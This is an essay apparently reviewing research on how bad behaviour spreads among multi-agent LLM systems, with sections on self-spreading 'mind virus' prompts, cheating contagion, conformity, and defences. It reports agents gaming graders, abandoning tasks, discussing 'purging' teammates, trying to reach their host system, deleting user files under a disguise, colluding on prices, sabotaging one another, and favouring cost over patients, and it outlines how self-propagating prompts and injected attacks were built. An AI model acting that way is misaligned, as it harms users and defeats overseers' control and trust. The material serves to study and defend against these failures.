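Anyone can read code that cheats. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested for a less visible kind of spread, in which agents pass on a preference without ever naming it. They relied on the fact that making a language model like one thing can change how much it likes something unrelated. For example, when they instructed Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to love the number 613, it became more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. They found such links by trying every three-digit number.

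The researchers arranged six agents in a chain. The first had a system prompt that made it favour the number, and the researchers asked it to spread its enthusiasm. The other five had ordinary system prompts. Each agent wrote a message to the next, and afterwards the researchers asked each agent 200 times about its favourite animal. They discarded the conversations in which an agent had mentioned the animal, which made up fewer than 1% of the total.

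Across ten numbers linked to lions, the first agent named the lion on average 427 times as often as an unprompted model, and the sixth named it 3.1 times as often. These figures exaggerate the hidden effect, because a conversation about any number made agents name the lion more often. Compared with randomly chosen numbers, the linked numbers raised the rate by the following factors.

| Agent | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
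|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in "lion" answers | 20.2× | 6.3× | 5.0× | 3.3× | 2.0× | 2.1× |

Most of the loss happened at the first hop, from the agent with the special system prompt to one that only read its message. After that the bias faded slowly. At the sixth agent, the researchers could still distinguish linked numbers from random ones for three of the ten animals they tested. Letting messages travel both up and down the chain made no significant difference.

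They also looked for numbers that made the model more or less truthful, and ran three-agent chains on questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy was higher with "truthful" numbers than with "deceitful" ones, by 1.0 percentage point in the first agent, 0.6 in the second and 0.4 in the third. These differences are statistically reliable but tiny. By comparison, an openly misaligned system prompt lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 63.4%.

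Of the agent experiments, this one looks most like emotional contagion. The agents pass on a preference without mentioning it, and the effect weakens with distance. The resemblance is partly an artefact of the design, since the agents discussed the number openly and the first one was instructed to promote it. The link between number and animal is also specific to each model. Agents running on another model might start favouring 613 without changing their preference for lions, whereas the spread of a mood does not depend on a link like this.

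### Ideas with instructions to spread

In the number experiment, later agents had no instructions to pass the preference on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas that come with such instructions, so an agent that adopts one also tries to spread it. To create these ideas, the researchers had a language model write many versions of a system prompt, kept the ones that spread best, and had the model vary those.

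The first setting was a team of six coding agents that shared files and could message one another. One agent had one of four ideas in its system prompt and could only send messages. Two of the ideas, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were fairly harmless. The other two were the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans. After 30 turns, a language model read each agent's memory file and judged whether the agent had clearly adopted the idea.

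The harmful ideas generally spread less well than the harmless ones. Only the harmless ideas spread in teams running on Claude Haiku 4.5, while both kinds spread in teams running on Gemini 3 Flash. The idea of AI supremacy also spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Where it did spread, agents often abandoned their assigned work, and some discussed isolating or "purging" teammates that had not joined them. The most serious actions were rare. In one of 20 trials, an agent tried to reach the system that manages the machine it was running on.

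These results go against the prediction that bad spreads more than good. The likely reason, which has no counterpart in the theory of moods, is that developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so an agent that recognises an idea as harmful has a reason to reject it. Whether an agent recognises the harm seems to matter more than the harm itself. When Papadopoulos and colleagues developed instructions to perform a particular action, the versions that spread presented the action as useful. One that led agents to delete a user's files described the deletion as tidying up after a previous user. Coding agents may likewise copy a disguised cheat because they don't recognise it as harmful. The comparison between harmful and harmless ideas is rough, because the researchers developed each prompt separately and some may have been better written.

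Adoption also depended heavily on the team's layout. The agent with the idea could message all five teammates in one layout but only one in the other, and that teammate could then talk to the rest. Adoption was low in the second layout because the idea rarely spread beyond the first recipient. But the prompts had evolved in the first layout, where the original agent could persuade everyone directly, so they had not been selected for their ability to make recipients persuade others.

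The researchers' second setting did select for this. Two agents met for a short conversation, and then the software wiped their contexts. An idea could survive only if an agent saved it to a file and brought it up when it later met a new partner. The researchers followed such chains for up to ten hops.

Many ideas kept spreading at a steady rate while their content drifted. A message about the rights of AI systems turned into a pact to treat the next agent as real. Another, about American dominance, became a note on the importance of the computer's operating system and processor. Each agent reworded the message and blended it with its existing instructions, usually making it milder, but the part that got the message passed on survived.

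The versions that kept their content mostly told each agent to copy the text exactly. Instructions to perform an action usually spread this way, and their infection rate dipped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly level. Spread also depended heavily on where the agent saved the text. Agents passed it on in 55% of their meetings if they saved it in a file that the software inserts into the system prompt at each start. Agents that saved it in an ordinary file passed it on in only 17%, mainly because they never raised the subject. If carriers pass an idea on in a share p of meetings, it will tend to grow when each carrier meets more than 1/p new agents, which is about two at 55%.

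The models again differed in susceptibility, and not simply by ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action instructions, and sometimes removed them from its own files and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant. GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the coding teams, was about as susceptible to the action instructions as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with a task were less likely than idle ones to spread the instructions, mostly because they carried on with the task without mentioning them.

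Tone may have helped these ideas spread. The most successful prompts often used mystical language about consciousness, resonance and persistence. Removing it made the ideas spread less well on average, especially the harmful ones, although one rewritten version spread better. In two open models, the internal pattern that distinguished this language from plain wording resembled the emotion vectors for states such as melancholy and contemplation. Strengthening the pattern made the models contact other agents more often. These results somewhat support the prediction that forceful expression spreads more. However, Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that the plain versions may also have contained a weaker appeal to pass the idea on.

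Ideas were much harder to spread outside these simple settings. When agents had to pass ideas on through posts on a simulated social network, the same methods produced nothing that kept spreading by persuasion. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the ideas they were meant to pass on. The researchers also searched activity on the real Moltbook and found several attempts to start such ideas, but none was very successful.

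### Team structure and one faulty member

A deviant agent can also damage a team's results without making other agents deviant, and the team's structure affects how much. The main evidence comes from *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, in which Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested six existing systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, models that are now several generations old. They made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it introduced subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages, and did not tell the other agents.

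| Structure | How messages flow | Fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | One agent oversees others that talk to each other | 5.5% |
| Flat | Agents talk to each other with nobody in charge | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

The order was the same for both models and both ways of introducing faults. Huang and colleagues suggest that hierarchies did best because the agent at the top sees several versions of an answer and can discard the faulty one. In a line, each agent may have only the faulty version to work from. The benefit of hierarchies is similar to the dilution in Hu and colleagues' chains, where correct solutions kept cheats from taking over.

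The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because the comparison includes only two systems of each structure and their tasks differed. One of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones handled only coding, while both hierarchical systems also did arithmetic, translation and text evaluation. Coding was by far the most fragile task, with an average fall of 22.6%, compared with 4.7% for translation. Some of the apparent advantage of hierarchies may therefore come from their easier mix of tasks.

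Increasing the share of messages with errors did more harm than putting more errors into each message, at least in coding. The errors occasionally helped. In a system where two agents debate and a third judges, inserting errors improved text evaluation by up to 12.1%. Hu and colleagues' experiments with a cheating planner show that a hierarchy also depends on the agent at the top, a position none of Huang and colleagues' faulty agents held.

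### Where the influence fades with distance

The analogy predicts that influence weakens with each hop, and in several experiments it did. Panic weakened along the lane of simulated people, the preference for lions shrank from agent to agent, and cheats mostly died out when the problems were easy enough for honest work to compete. Ideologies often lost their content within ten hops, though something continued to spread.

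In other cases the influence holds steady or grows. Instructions that agents copy word for word are as strong at the tenth hop as at the third. People cannot pass on a mood this way, because each person has to express it anew. But exact copying does not explain the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains, where agents rewrote the cheat at every hop and it became more infectious.

The difference may come from which messages were passed on. In the chains about lions, every agent's message went to the next agent, whether or not it carried the bias well. In the coding chains, only code that passed the test went forward, and agents copied some cheats more readily than others, so each hop favoured the versions that spread best. Rewording then supplied new variants for this selection, rather than only weakening the message. Rumours and chain letters, which people edit and selectively repeat, are a closer human parallel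 than moods.

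## Group effects that need no deviant member

When several agents in a team cheat, one may have influenced the rest, or each may have responded separately to the same incentive. Researchers who study people also have trouble telling these explanations apart, because friends resemble each other for many reasons besides influence.

### Happiness among friends

Fowler and Christakis (2008) made the best-known claim that happiness spreads well beyond a person's own friends, in *Dynamic spread of happiness in a large social network*. They followed 4,739 people in the Framingham Heart Study from 1983 to 2003, and classed people as happy by much the same standard that Hill and colleagues used for contentment. Happy people tended to have happy friends, and the link was still detectable among their friends' friends' friends.

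The researchers kept the map of relationships and shuffled people's happiness across it 1,000 times to find out how much clustering chance would produce. Happy people clustered more in the real network than in the shuffled ones, but this test can't show why.

When a friend living within a mile became happy, a person's own chance of being happy rose by 25% (95% confidence interval 1% to 57%). The figure was 34% for next-door neighbours and 8% for spouses who lived together. The study found no effect between coworkers, which makes the result harder to apply to work teams. But the examinations were years apart, so this doesn't contradict the studies in which colleagues' moods rose and fell together.

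Yale Daily News' *Are your friends making you fat?* (2009) covered a dispute over a similar claim about obesity. Christakis conceded that clusters form in a network for three reasons: people befriend others like themselves, friends share surroundings, and friends influence one another. He argued that his analysis had accounted for all three.

Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, tested the usual statistical methods on traits that can hardly spread between friends. Their data covered several thousand American adolescents who had each named a friend. According to the study's abstract, a friend's acne raised a person's odds of acne by 62%, and a friend's headaches raised the odds of headaches by 47%. Each extra centimetre in a friend's height was associated with about 0.2 centimetres in the person's height. All three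 effects shrank and lost statistical significance once the researchers controlled for shared surroundings.

The results for acne and headaches were not significant even before that adjustment, so height is the only clear false positive. That one case shows that these methods can indicate contagion where there is none, but it doesn't show that happiness fails to spread.

In 2011 the statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas argued that better controls may not be enough to distinguish contagion from similarity between friends. Suppose that people who love the outdoors befriend one another, and that a new park gradually makes them all happier. Someone whose friend has become happy is then more likely to love the outdoors, and so more likely to become happy too, even if neither friend influences the other. Controlling for the person's earlier happiness does not help, because the park affects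 how happiness changes. Researchers would have to measure every trait that influences both friendship and happiness, and they rarely know all of them.

Shalizi and Thomas also criticised a test based on the direction of friendship. If Ann names Bob as a friend but Bob does not name Ann, Bob should influence Ann more than she influences him, whereas shared surroundings should affect both equally. Fowler and Christakis had expected influence to vary with who named whom, but Shalizi and Thomas showed with simple examples that data can show this kind of asymmetry even when neither friend influences the other.

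Stronger evidence comes from cases where something outside the friendship changes one person's mood. Fowler and Christakis cite a study in which students randomly assigned to a mildly depressed roommate became more depressed over three months. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) found that rainfall changed the emotional content of Facebook users' posts and of posts by their friends in cities where it was dry. People do not choose friends by the day's weather, so similarity between friends is an unlikely explanation, although the study measured what people wrote and not how they felt. Christakis and Fowler later wrote that experiments give more robust evidence of network effects.

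Agents that run on the same model are like people with similar temperaments, and their common task and instructions are like shared surroundings. Agents can also select themselves into a group. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents in an OpenAI test coordinated without permission in July 2026, but that those that joined in were probably already misbehaving, so the strength of any spread is unclear. Experimenters who study agents have a great advantage because they can run the same team on the same task again with a single member changed.

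### Acting alike without contact

Anthropic's report on multiagent systems gives several examples of agents that behaved alike only because they were alike. In one experiment, 30 agents came online at the same moment to build a game together, and 18 of them set up a separate line of work on the shared code under the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents wrote short stories with no guidance on the subject, and several of them, across several runs, titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Copying within a team cannot explain why the title turned up in different runs, although someone who saw two of these stories side by side would naturally assume it.

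Agents managing job queues on a system with limited capacity, and with no other way to coordinate, flooded it with automatic requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Every agent had the same reason to send requests more often, so none of them had to copy a misbehaving agent.

In other cases the agents did react to one another, but no member had to be unusual. Anthropic told three to eight agents to maximise their own profits by selling goods that cost each of them the same amount. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

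Conflict can also arise without a deviant member. Anthropic told three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling any of them about the other two. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began disabling one another's accounts and killing one another's processes. All three were following their instructions, which were incompatible, though an investigator reading the logs might blame whichever agent attacked first.

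Isolating the agents is the obvious test for cases like the branch name. If agents that cannot read one another's work make the same choice just as often, contact isn't needed to explain it. Isolation would not help with the queue or the translation dispute, because it would remove the conflict along with the influence. In those cases, an experimenter could replace the agent that started the conflict with one that holds back. If the conflict no longer occurs, the original agent mattered, but if another agent starts it, the situation was the cause.

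### Cheating without an example

Agents may also cheat because their instructions make cheating look worthwhile. When Vaid's instructions included the acceptance sentence, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, although they worked alone and saw no cheats. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated, but these agents were team members with an empty record, so the sentence was not the only difference between the groups. It probably accounts for most of the gap, though, because only 7% of agents that worked alone without the sentence cheated in an earlier experiment.

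Vaid's teams had a 33% cheating rate in their first round. At that rate, about 40% of four-member teams would contain two or more cheaters by chance.

Differences between tasks make chance look even more like contagion. In an invented example, agents cheat 60% of the time on half the problems and 6% of the time on the other half, or 33% overall. All the agents in a team work on the same problem and never communicate. If one of them cheats, the problem is probably from the first half, so a given teammate also cheats 55% of the time. If that agent is honest, the teammate cheats 22% of the time. Cheaters' teammates are therefore about two and a half times as likely to cheat as honest agents' teammates, even though no agent influences another. The shared problem has the same effect as a neighbourhood shared by friends, and researchers can avoid it by comparing agents on the same problem, as Vaid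 did in the main analyses.

An experimenter can separate incentive from influence by keeping the instructions fixed and changing only whether a cheat is visible. Vaid's results show that both matter, because a visible cheat greatly increased cheating even without the acceptance sentence. The incentive can therefore explain how the first cheat arises, and so many others can follow because agents see it in the record.

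Honest teammates can also influence whether an agent cheats. After seeing six honest teammates fail, 14% of agents cheated, while none of the 155 agents in equally large teams with an empty record did.

### Diffusion of responsibility

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané showed that people were less likely to help in an apparent emergency if they believed others were present. Each person could assume that somebody else would act. *Aligning AI Teams* tests whether agents behave similarly by giving the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine. The team had a project manager and eight coders, none of them deviant and all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the coders shared a workspace but could not message one another.

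In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of at least $1,445. The agents could not meet both targets and had to choose between safety and cost.

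Teams chose savings more often than lone agents did, and their programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases. The gap in that share was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

In a second task, the program had to recommend 50 of 90 news articles, about half of which were misinformation. It was supposed to get at least 5 million views and keep misinformation to 5% of the list. Neither goal was achievable, because the 50 most popular articles had only about 4.3 million views in total, and with only about 45 genuine articles, any list of 50 had to include around five false ones. Teams again did worse on safety, but this time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's gap on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its gap on another.

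To look for the cause, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than lone agents, at least with Mythos Preview. Across all the models, lone agents had a safety advantage of 24.1 points on the sepsis task. Controlling for testing reduced this to 18.4 points, also controlling for noticing harm reduced it to 16.8, and adding attempted fixes reduced it to 3.9, so the three behaviours together account for 84% of the gap.

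This evidence is only suggestive because the researchers did not control which runs included a test or a fix. Most of the reduction comes from attempted fixes, which are so close to the outcome that a strong link is unsurprising. Sonnet 4.6 also had access to each run's outcome when it judged the transcripts, although it had to support every judgement with a quotation. On the news task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap. Better evidence comes from teams in which the researchers made one coder explicitly responsible for safety, because they controlled that change and the sepsis gap mostly closed.

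Unlike the influence of a bad example, diffusion of responsibility requires no bad message. An experimenter could test for it by telling a lone agent that it is one of nine and showing it nothing written by the other eight. If the agent then checks less, believing that it has teammates is enough to cause the drop. A drop that appears only after the agent reads a careless teammate's work is better explained by that teammate's influence.

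Vaid's results suggest that a sense of shared responsibility does not lead agents to break an explicit rule. Only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when their record was empty. All 159 worked on the same problem and ran on an OpenAI model, so the comparison with the Claude teams is loose. Still, the result fits the idea that agents in teams mainly leave things undone.

### Following the majority

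An agent may also follow the majority of its teammates rather than any particular one. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured this in nine models, using 100 pairs of opposing opinions on subjects from immigration to pizza. At each step, the software picked one of 50 agents at random, showed it a list of the others' opinions, and asked which opinion it would support. The agents had no memory, gave no reasons and did no other work.

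The chance that an agent picked the first opinion closely followed an S-shaped curve:

P = ½ × {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

The variable m is the balance of opinion, from −1 when all agents hold the second opinion to 1 when all hold the first. β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning toward one of the opinions. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The same equation describes magnets, where each atom tends to line up with the others and an outside field pulls them all in one direction.

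Suppose that β is 2 and h is 0.1. When opinion is evenly divided, an agent picks the first opinion 60% of the time. But when 95% of the others hold the second opinion, it picks the first only 4% of the time. A group that starts evenly divided therefore ends up with the first opinion, while one that starts with more than about 60% on the other side usually stays there. De Marzo and colleagues show that a group can get stuck against its own leaning only if β is above 1 and h, ignoring its sign, is smaller than

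√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β),

which is about 0.27 when β is 2.

By this measure, groups running on Google's Gemma 3 27B could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for a small Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. Gemma groups that started evenly divided settled on gender self-identification over classification by biological sex. When 90% of agents started out favoring biological sex, virtually every group kept that position. Gemma groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always returned to renewables.

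De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck state "collective misalignment", meaning only that a group has ended up opposite to where it would have gone by itself. Neither side of a pair has to be harmful. The experimenters chose the starting majority, so the experiments show how a group can stay on the wrong side but don't show how it would get there.

Deviant agents can also reverse a group's view, but it usually takes many of them. The researchers added agents that never changed their opinion and later removed them. Adding 35 to the 50 ordinary agents permanently reversed a Gemma group's view on gender classification, whereas adding 225 had no lasting effect on its view of renewable energy. In the most vulnerable cases, adding a number equal to less than 10% of the group was enough. The new view lasts after the deviants leave because each member now sees that most of the others hold it.

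The number of deviants also distinguishes conformity from the influence of one member. An agent that follows the majority should ignore one cheat among six teammates. With β at 2 and no leaning of its own, it would cheat about 7% of the time, but in Vaid's experiment 76% of agents cheated. A strong leaning towards cheating, held back by the honest majority, is unlikely to explain the difference, because agents with an empty record had no such majority and still seldom cheated unless their instructions included the acceptance sentence. Conformity therefore explains little of how cheating spreads from one member, though it may help sustain cheating once most of a team cheats.

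Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that following the majority lets very large groups of agents reach agreement without outside prompting, but can also lead them to adopt wrong answers.

### Group size

A group can develop a preference that its members did not have. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied a game in which pairs of agents each pick one of two words, gaining 100 points if the words match and losing 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters but never sees what the whole group is doing. For most of the study, the researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate groups. The simulations closely matched direct runs with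 the models.

Groups of 24 agents sometimes exaggerated a preference their members already had, sometimes developed one where their members had none, and sometimes settled on the word their members had initially liked less. Individual agents in all four models leaned nearly the same way between "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

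These reversals are possible because an agent may prefer one word before its first encounter and another after several. If agents switch to a word after a single mismatch but abandon it only after three, that word can win even if few agents start with it.

Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose with size.

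| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Flint and colleagues point out that by misalignment they mean a mismatch between individual and group preferences, which has no direct connection with human values.

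A small group tends to settle on whichever word gets ahead early, which is largely a matter of luck. Someone who reads the log afterwards will find an agent that used the winning word first, and may take it for the source. Running the group many times from the same start can test this. If one agent matters, changing its instructions should change the result, and its influence should persist when it is moved to another position. No particular agent was the source if the result depends only on which one happened to go first.

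### Comparisons that isolate one member

A sound test of contagion starts with a planted deviant, because whatever makes an agent go wrong on its own may also affect its teammates. The test then needs several comparisons, each of which rules out a different rival explanation.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Team in contact and the same agents in isolation | Contact matters, beyond the shared model and task |
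| Team with a planted deviant and matched team with no planted member | Adding this member changes the others |
| Team with a neutral planted member and team with no planted member | Any scripted member changes the others |
| Planted deviant and neutral planted member | Deviance matters, beyond the presence of a scripted member |
| Same deviant with one feature of its message changed | That feature matters |

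Many of the experiments on people and agents lack at least one of these controls. The salary committees had no neutral actor, and Vaid planted a cheater in every large network. Chang and colleagues ran some games without a malicious player, and some models still drifted, but their mixed games changed two players at once.

The neutral member should have the same position in the team as the deviant and send the same number of messages, of about the same length. Otherwise an agent might seem contagious when it has only distracted its teammates with too much text. Hsing and colleagues came close to this control when they compared their cooperative agents with ones trained on general reasoning problems.

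Vaid's label experiments are the best example of changing one feature at a time. Researchers could test mood the same way by changing only the tone of a message, after checking that readers notice the difference.

Experimenters need to test several models because models differ greatly in how readily they copy a cheat. They should also treat each team as one observation when its members can read one another's work, since agents that copied the same teammate are not independent evidence.

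### An audit of a contagion measure

Even with good comparisons, the software that runs an experiment can produce the effect by itself. *The Contagion Tensor* (Liu, 2026), for example, proposes a measure of contagion and also shows how that measure can go wrong.

The measure calculates how far an agent's answers are from an even split across categories. Liu averages this over agents and time, then divides the result for a team by the result for isolated agents. A ratio above 1 is supposed to mean that interaction has amplified the agents' biases, and a ratio below 1 that it has weakened them.

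In a simulation, the average ratio was 0.84 for teams that received text and 1.40 for teams that received images. The higher ratio for images, which seemed to show that images make bias spread, came mostly from a piece of code that shifted the agents' answers whenever the input was an image. When Liu switched off that code and left everything else the same, including the random numbers, the ratio for images fell to 0.87 and the ratio for text did not change.

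Liu then ran agents that never communicated. With the code on, their ratios for images were between 1.48 and 1.55, higher than those of the teams that communicated. With the code off, they were close to 1. The apparent contagion therefore occurred, and was stronger, among agents that could not influence one another.

The measure allowed this mistake because it records only how uneven each agent's answers are, so an agent with a strong bias of its own scores the same as one that picked up the bias from a teammate. Liu also tried a version that compares agents directly with one another, but it too gave high ratios for images while the extra code was running.

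Earlier versions of the work produced other false alarms. One text condition had a ratio of 3.30 with only five repetitions, but the ratio fell to about 1 with more repetitions and identical instructions for every agent. Another experiment produced three contradictory results (0.00, 8.17 and 11.45) because the baseline changed between versions.

Liu's tests on real models are less convincing than the audit. Teams running on GPT-4o mini had a ratio of 1.72 with images and 1.02 with text, which Liu takes as support for the original prediction. But the baseline was isolated agents that read text, and Liu lists no real-model condition in which isolated agents saw the images. The images may simply have made each agent's answers more uneven, as the extra code did in the simulation.

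These agents did not exchange messages either. At every third step, the software moved each agent's distribution of answers 30% of the way towards the team's average. Averaging makes any agents' distributions more alike, so it could have been the sole reason that agents with different personalities converged, at a ratio of 0.88. A test of influence would have to let the agents read one another's answers and decide whether to change their own.

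## What slows or reverses the spread

Attempts to stop bad behaviour from spreading also test explanations of why it spreads. If agents catch a deviant teammate's mood, a calm or cheerful member should help. If they copy its method or take its example as permission, correcting or removing that example should help more.

There is little evidence that calming slows the spread. Calm members barely reduced panic in the simulated crowd. Adding the "calm" vector to Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations reduced cheating, but a teammate cannot change another agent's activations directly. Researchers have tested corrections much more thoroughly.

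### Warnings from honest teammates

In one of Vaid's experiments, the record showed a teammate's cheat without a label or an acceptance sentence, and 54 of 84 agents copied it. When an honest teammate posted a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule against cheating, 18 of 84 copied it. The cheat was still in the record, so most of the agents who got this message had a working method and didn't use it.

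Warnings reduced cheating, and two worked better than one. In an experiment where one of six teammates had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 when there was one, and 2 when there were two.

Warnings were much less effective when the cheat was labelled "accepted". After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled and 82% when it was labelled. This is strong evidence for the permission account, because only the sign of approval differed. An agent may reasonably give more weight to the system that grades its work than to a teammate who disagrees with the grade.

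An honest agent's note in the record, placed above its own code, made almost no difference, with 78 of 84 agents cheating instead of 81. Chat may still be a better place for a warning, but much of its apparent advantage over the note comes from the missing label. The note was tested alongside an accepted cheat, and in that situation 82% of agents cheated even after a chat warning, compared with 93% after the note.

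In the networks of 256 agents, 12% of ordinary agents were cheating after three rounds when the planted honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. The honest agents made up a quarter of each network, a larger share than most real teams could count on.

Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests and any warnings have reached the team. The timing matters because agents that notice a cheat may be unable to stop it. Vaid cites a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents reported a cheat to the rest of their group but had no tools to stop it from spreading.

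### Warnings in advance

Developers can also warn agents before they meet a deviant. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to the file that the software inserts into an agent's system prompt, warning about "mind viruses", patterns of thought that promote their own spread. Agents with this warning almost never adopted self-spreading instructions that told them to perform an action, even when the researchers tried to evolve versions that could overcome the warning. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to rewrite its own file, so the correction spread back towards the source.

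It is unclear why this warning worked so well when most of Vaid's agents copied an accepted cheat despite standing instructions not to cheat. One likely reason is that a message with instructions to save it and send it on is easy to recognise once someone has described the pattern, whereas a cheat can look like ordinary code. Agents also lose nothing by ignoring a self-spreading message, but Vaid's agents could not pass the tests without cheating.

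### False memories of good conduct

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tried to protect agents with an example. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, using OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations. After the team had started its research, an attacker sent one agent a message designed to make the laboratory's robot mix chemicals that would explode.

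Some teams received a "vaccine", a false first memory of refusing an unrelated malicious request, such as one to send the laboratory's microscope to a particular address. In a more active version, the agent also remembered warning its colleagues. Other teams had general safety instructions in their system prompts instead.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| False memory of refusing | 83.3% |
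| Instruction to beware of suspicious messages | 87.2% |
| Instruction to resist their spread as well | 87.8% |
| False memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% |

With 180 runs in each row, the active vaccine clearly worked better than no defence, but its lead over the plain instructions could easily be chance. The details of the example mattered most for the weakest model, GPT-4o mini. It avoided an explosion in 50% of runs with no defence and did no better with a memory of refusing, but it avoided one in 86% of runs when the memory also included warning others.

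A vaccine of this kind relies on models' tendency to follow examples in their context, which also lets cheating spread. The vaccine gives the agent a good example that appears to come from its own past.

To test whether the defences reduced cooperation, Peigné and colleagues gave agents harmless but unusual requests, such as a colleague might make, and counted how many the agents carried out. The defences tended to make agents less cooperative, though only in some models. Defences could therefore make a team somewhat less cooperative even if no deviant agent ever joins it.

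### Repeating the prompt and restating traits

Chang and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the default player from drifting in their mixed games. In one, the software repeated the player's system prompt before each of its responses. In the other, the software also added a statement expressing a trait on which the player had scored above 0.85 before the game. For agreeableness, the statement might be that it is important to treat people with kindness and respect.

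| Model and trait | Untreated | Prompt repeated | Prompt repeated, trait restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, agreeableness | −0.32 | −0.46 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Machiavellianism | +0.36 | +0.45 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, agreeableness | −0.15 | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Machiavellianism | +0.25 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, agreeableness | +0.03 | −0.09 | +0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Machiavellianism | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.19 |

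Repeating the prompt worsened the drift in three of the four models, while restating the traits prevented most of it. The fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, hardly changed on either trait whatever the researchers did.

Chang and colleagues explain this by saying that a system prompt leaves out much of a model's character, such as its agreeableness, so repeating the prompt doesn't preserve it. That may explain why repetition doesn't help, but not why it does harm. A simpler explanation is that each repetition of the default prompt repeated the instruction to compete. Qwen's results support this. It became less Machiavellian without intervention and more Machiavellian when the researchers repeated its prompt, although the other players had the same roles in both cases. Repeating a prompt that described a cooperative player would test this directly.

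The success of the trait statements is also less certain than it looks, because they came from the same collection as the questionnaire and were still in the model's context when it answered. A model that has just read that it believes in kindness will probably say so when asked. Llama's game results changed little, with the malicious player winning about 86% of games under both treatments.

If the statements do change behaviour, they may work like the anchor in the model of averaged moods. That would explain why their frequency seems to matter. When the software added statements in only about a quarter of turns, Llama's agreeableness fell by 0.35, about as much as with no treatment. This comparison is rough because the games with fewer statements included only the prisoner's dilemma.

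### Reviewing work before others see it

Hu and colleagues tested code review in teams where a cheating planner gave plans to an honest coder. They asked the coder to check, before submitting, whether its code solved the problem or only exploited the grader. This reduced cheating in every model they tested, but most models still cheated sometimes.

A separate verifier agent that could accept or reject each submission did better. It blocked most cheats when it acted as a final check. When the software sent the verifier's objections back to the planner and coder for another attempt, every verifier reduced the number of cheats that got through, several of them to zero or nearly zero. However, most verifiers let more cheats through when told that the code had passed all its tests. Passing an automated check can therefore mislead a reviewer as well as the teammates who copy the code.

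Review has a cost, because even the verifiers that let almost no cheats through also rejected some honest solutions. This wastes work, and it can also help cheating to spread. Hu and colleagues show that if a verifier stands between each agent and the next, the reproduction factor becomes

R with review = R × (share of cheats accepted) / (share of honest passing work accepted).

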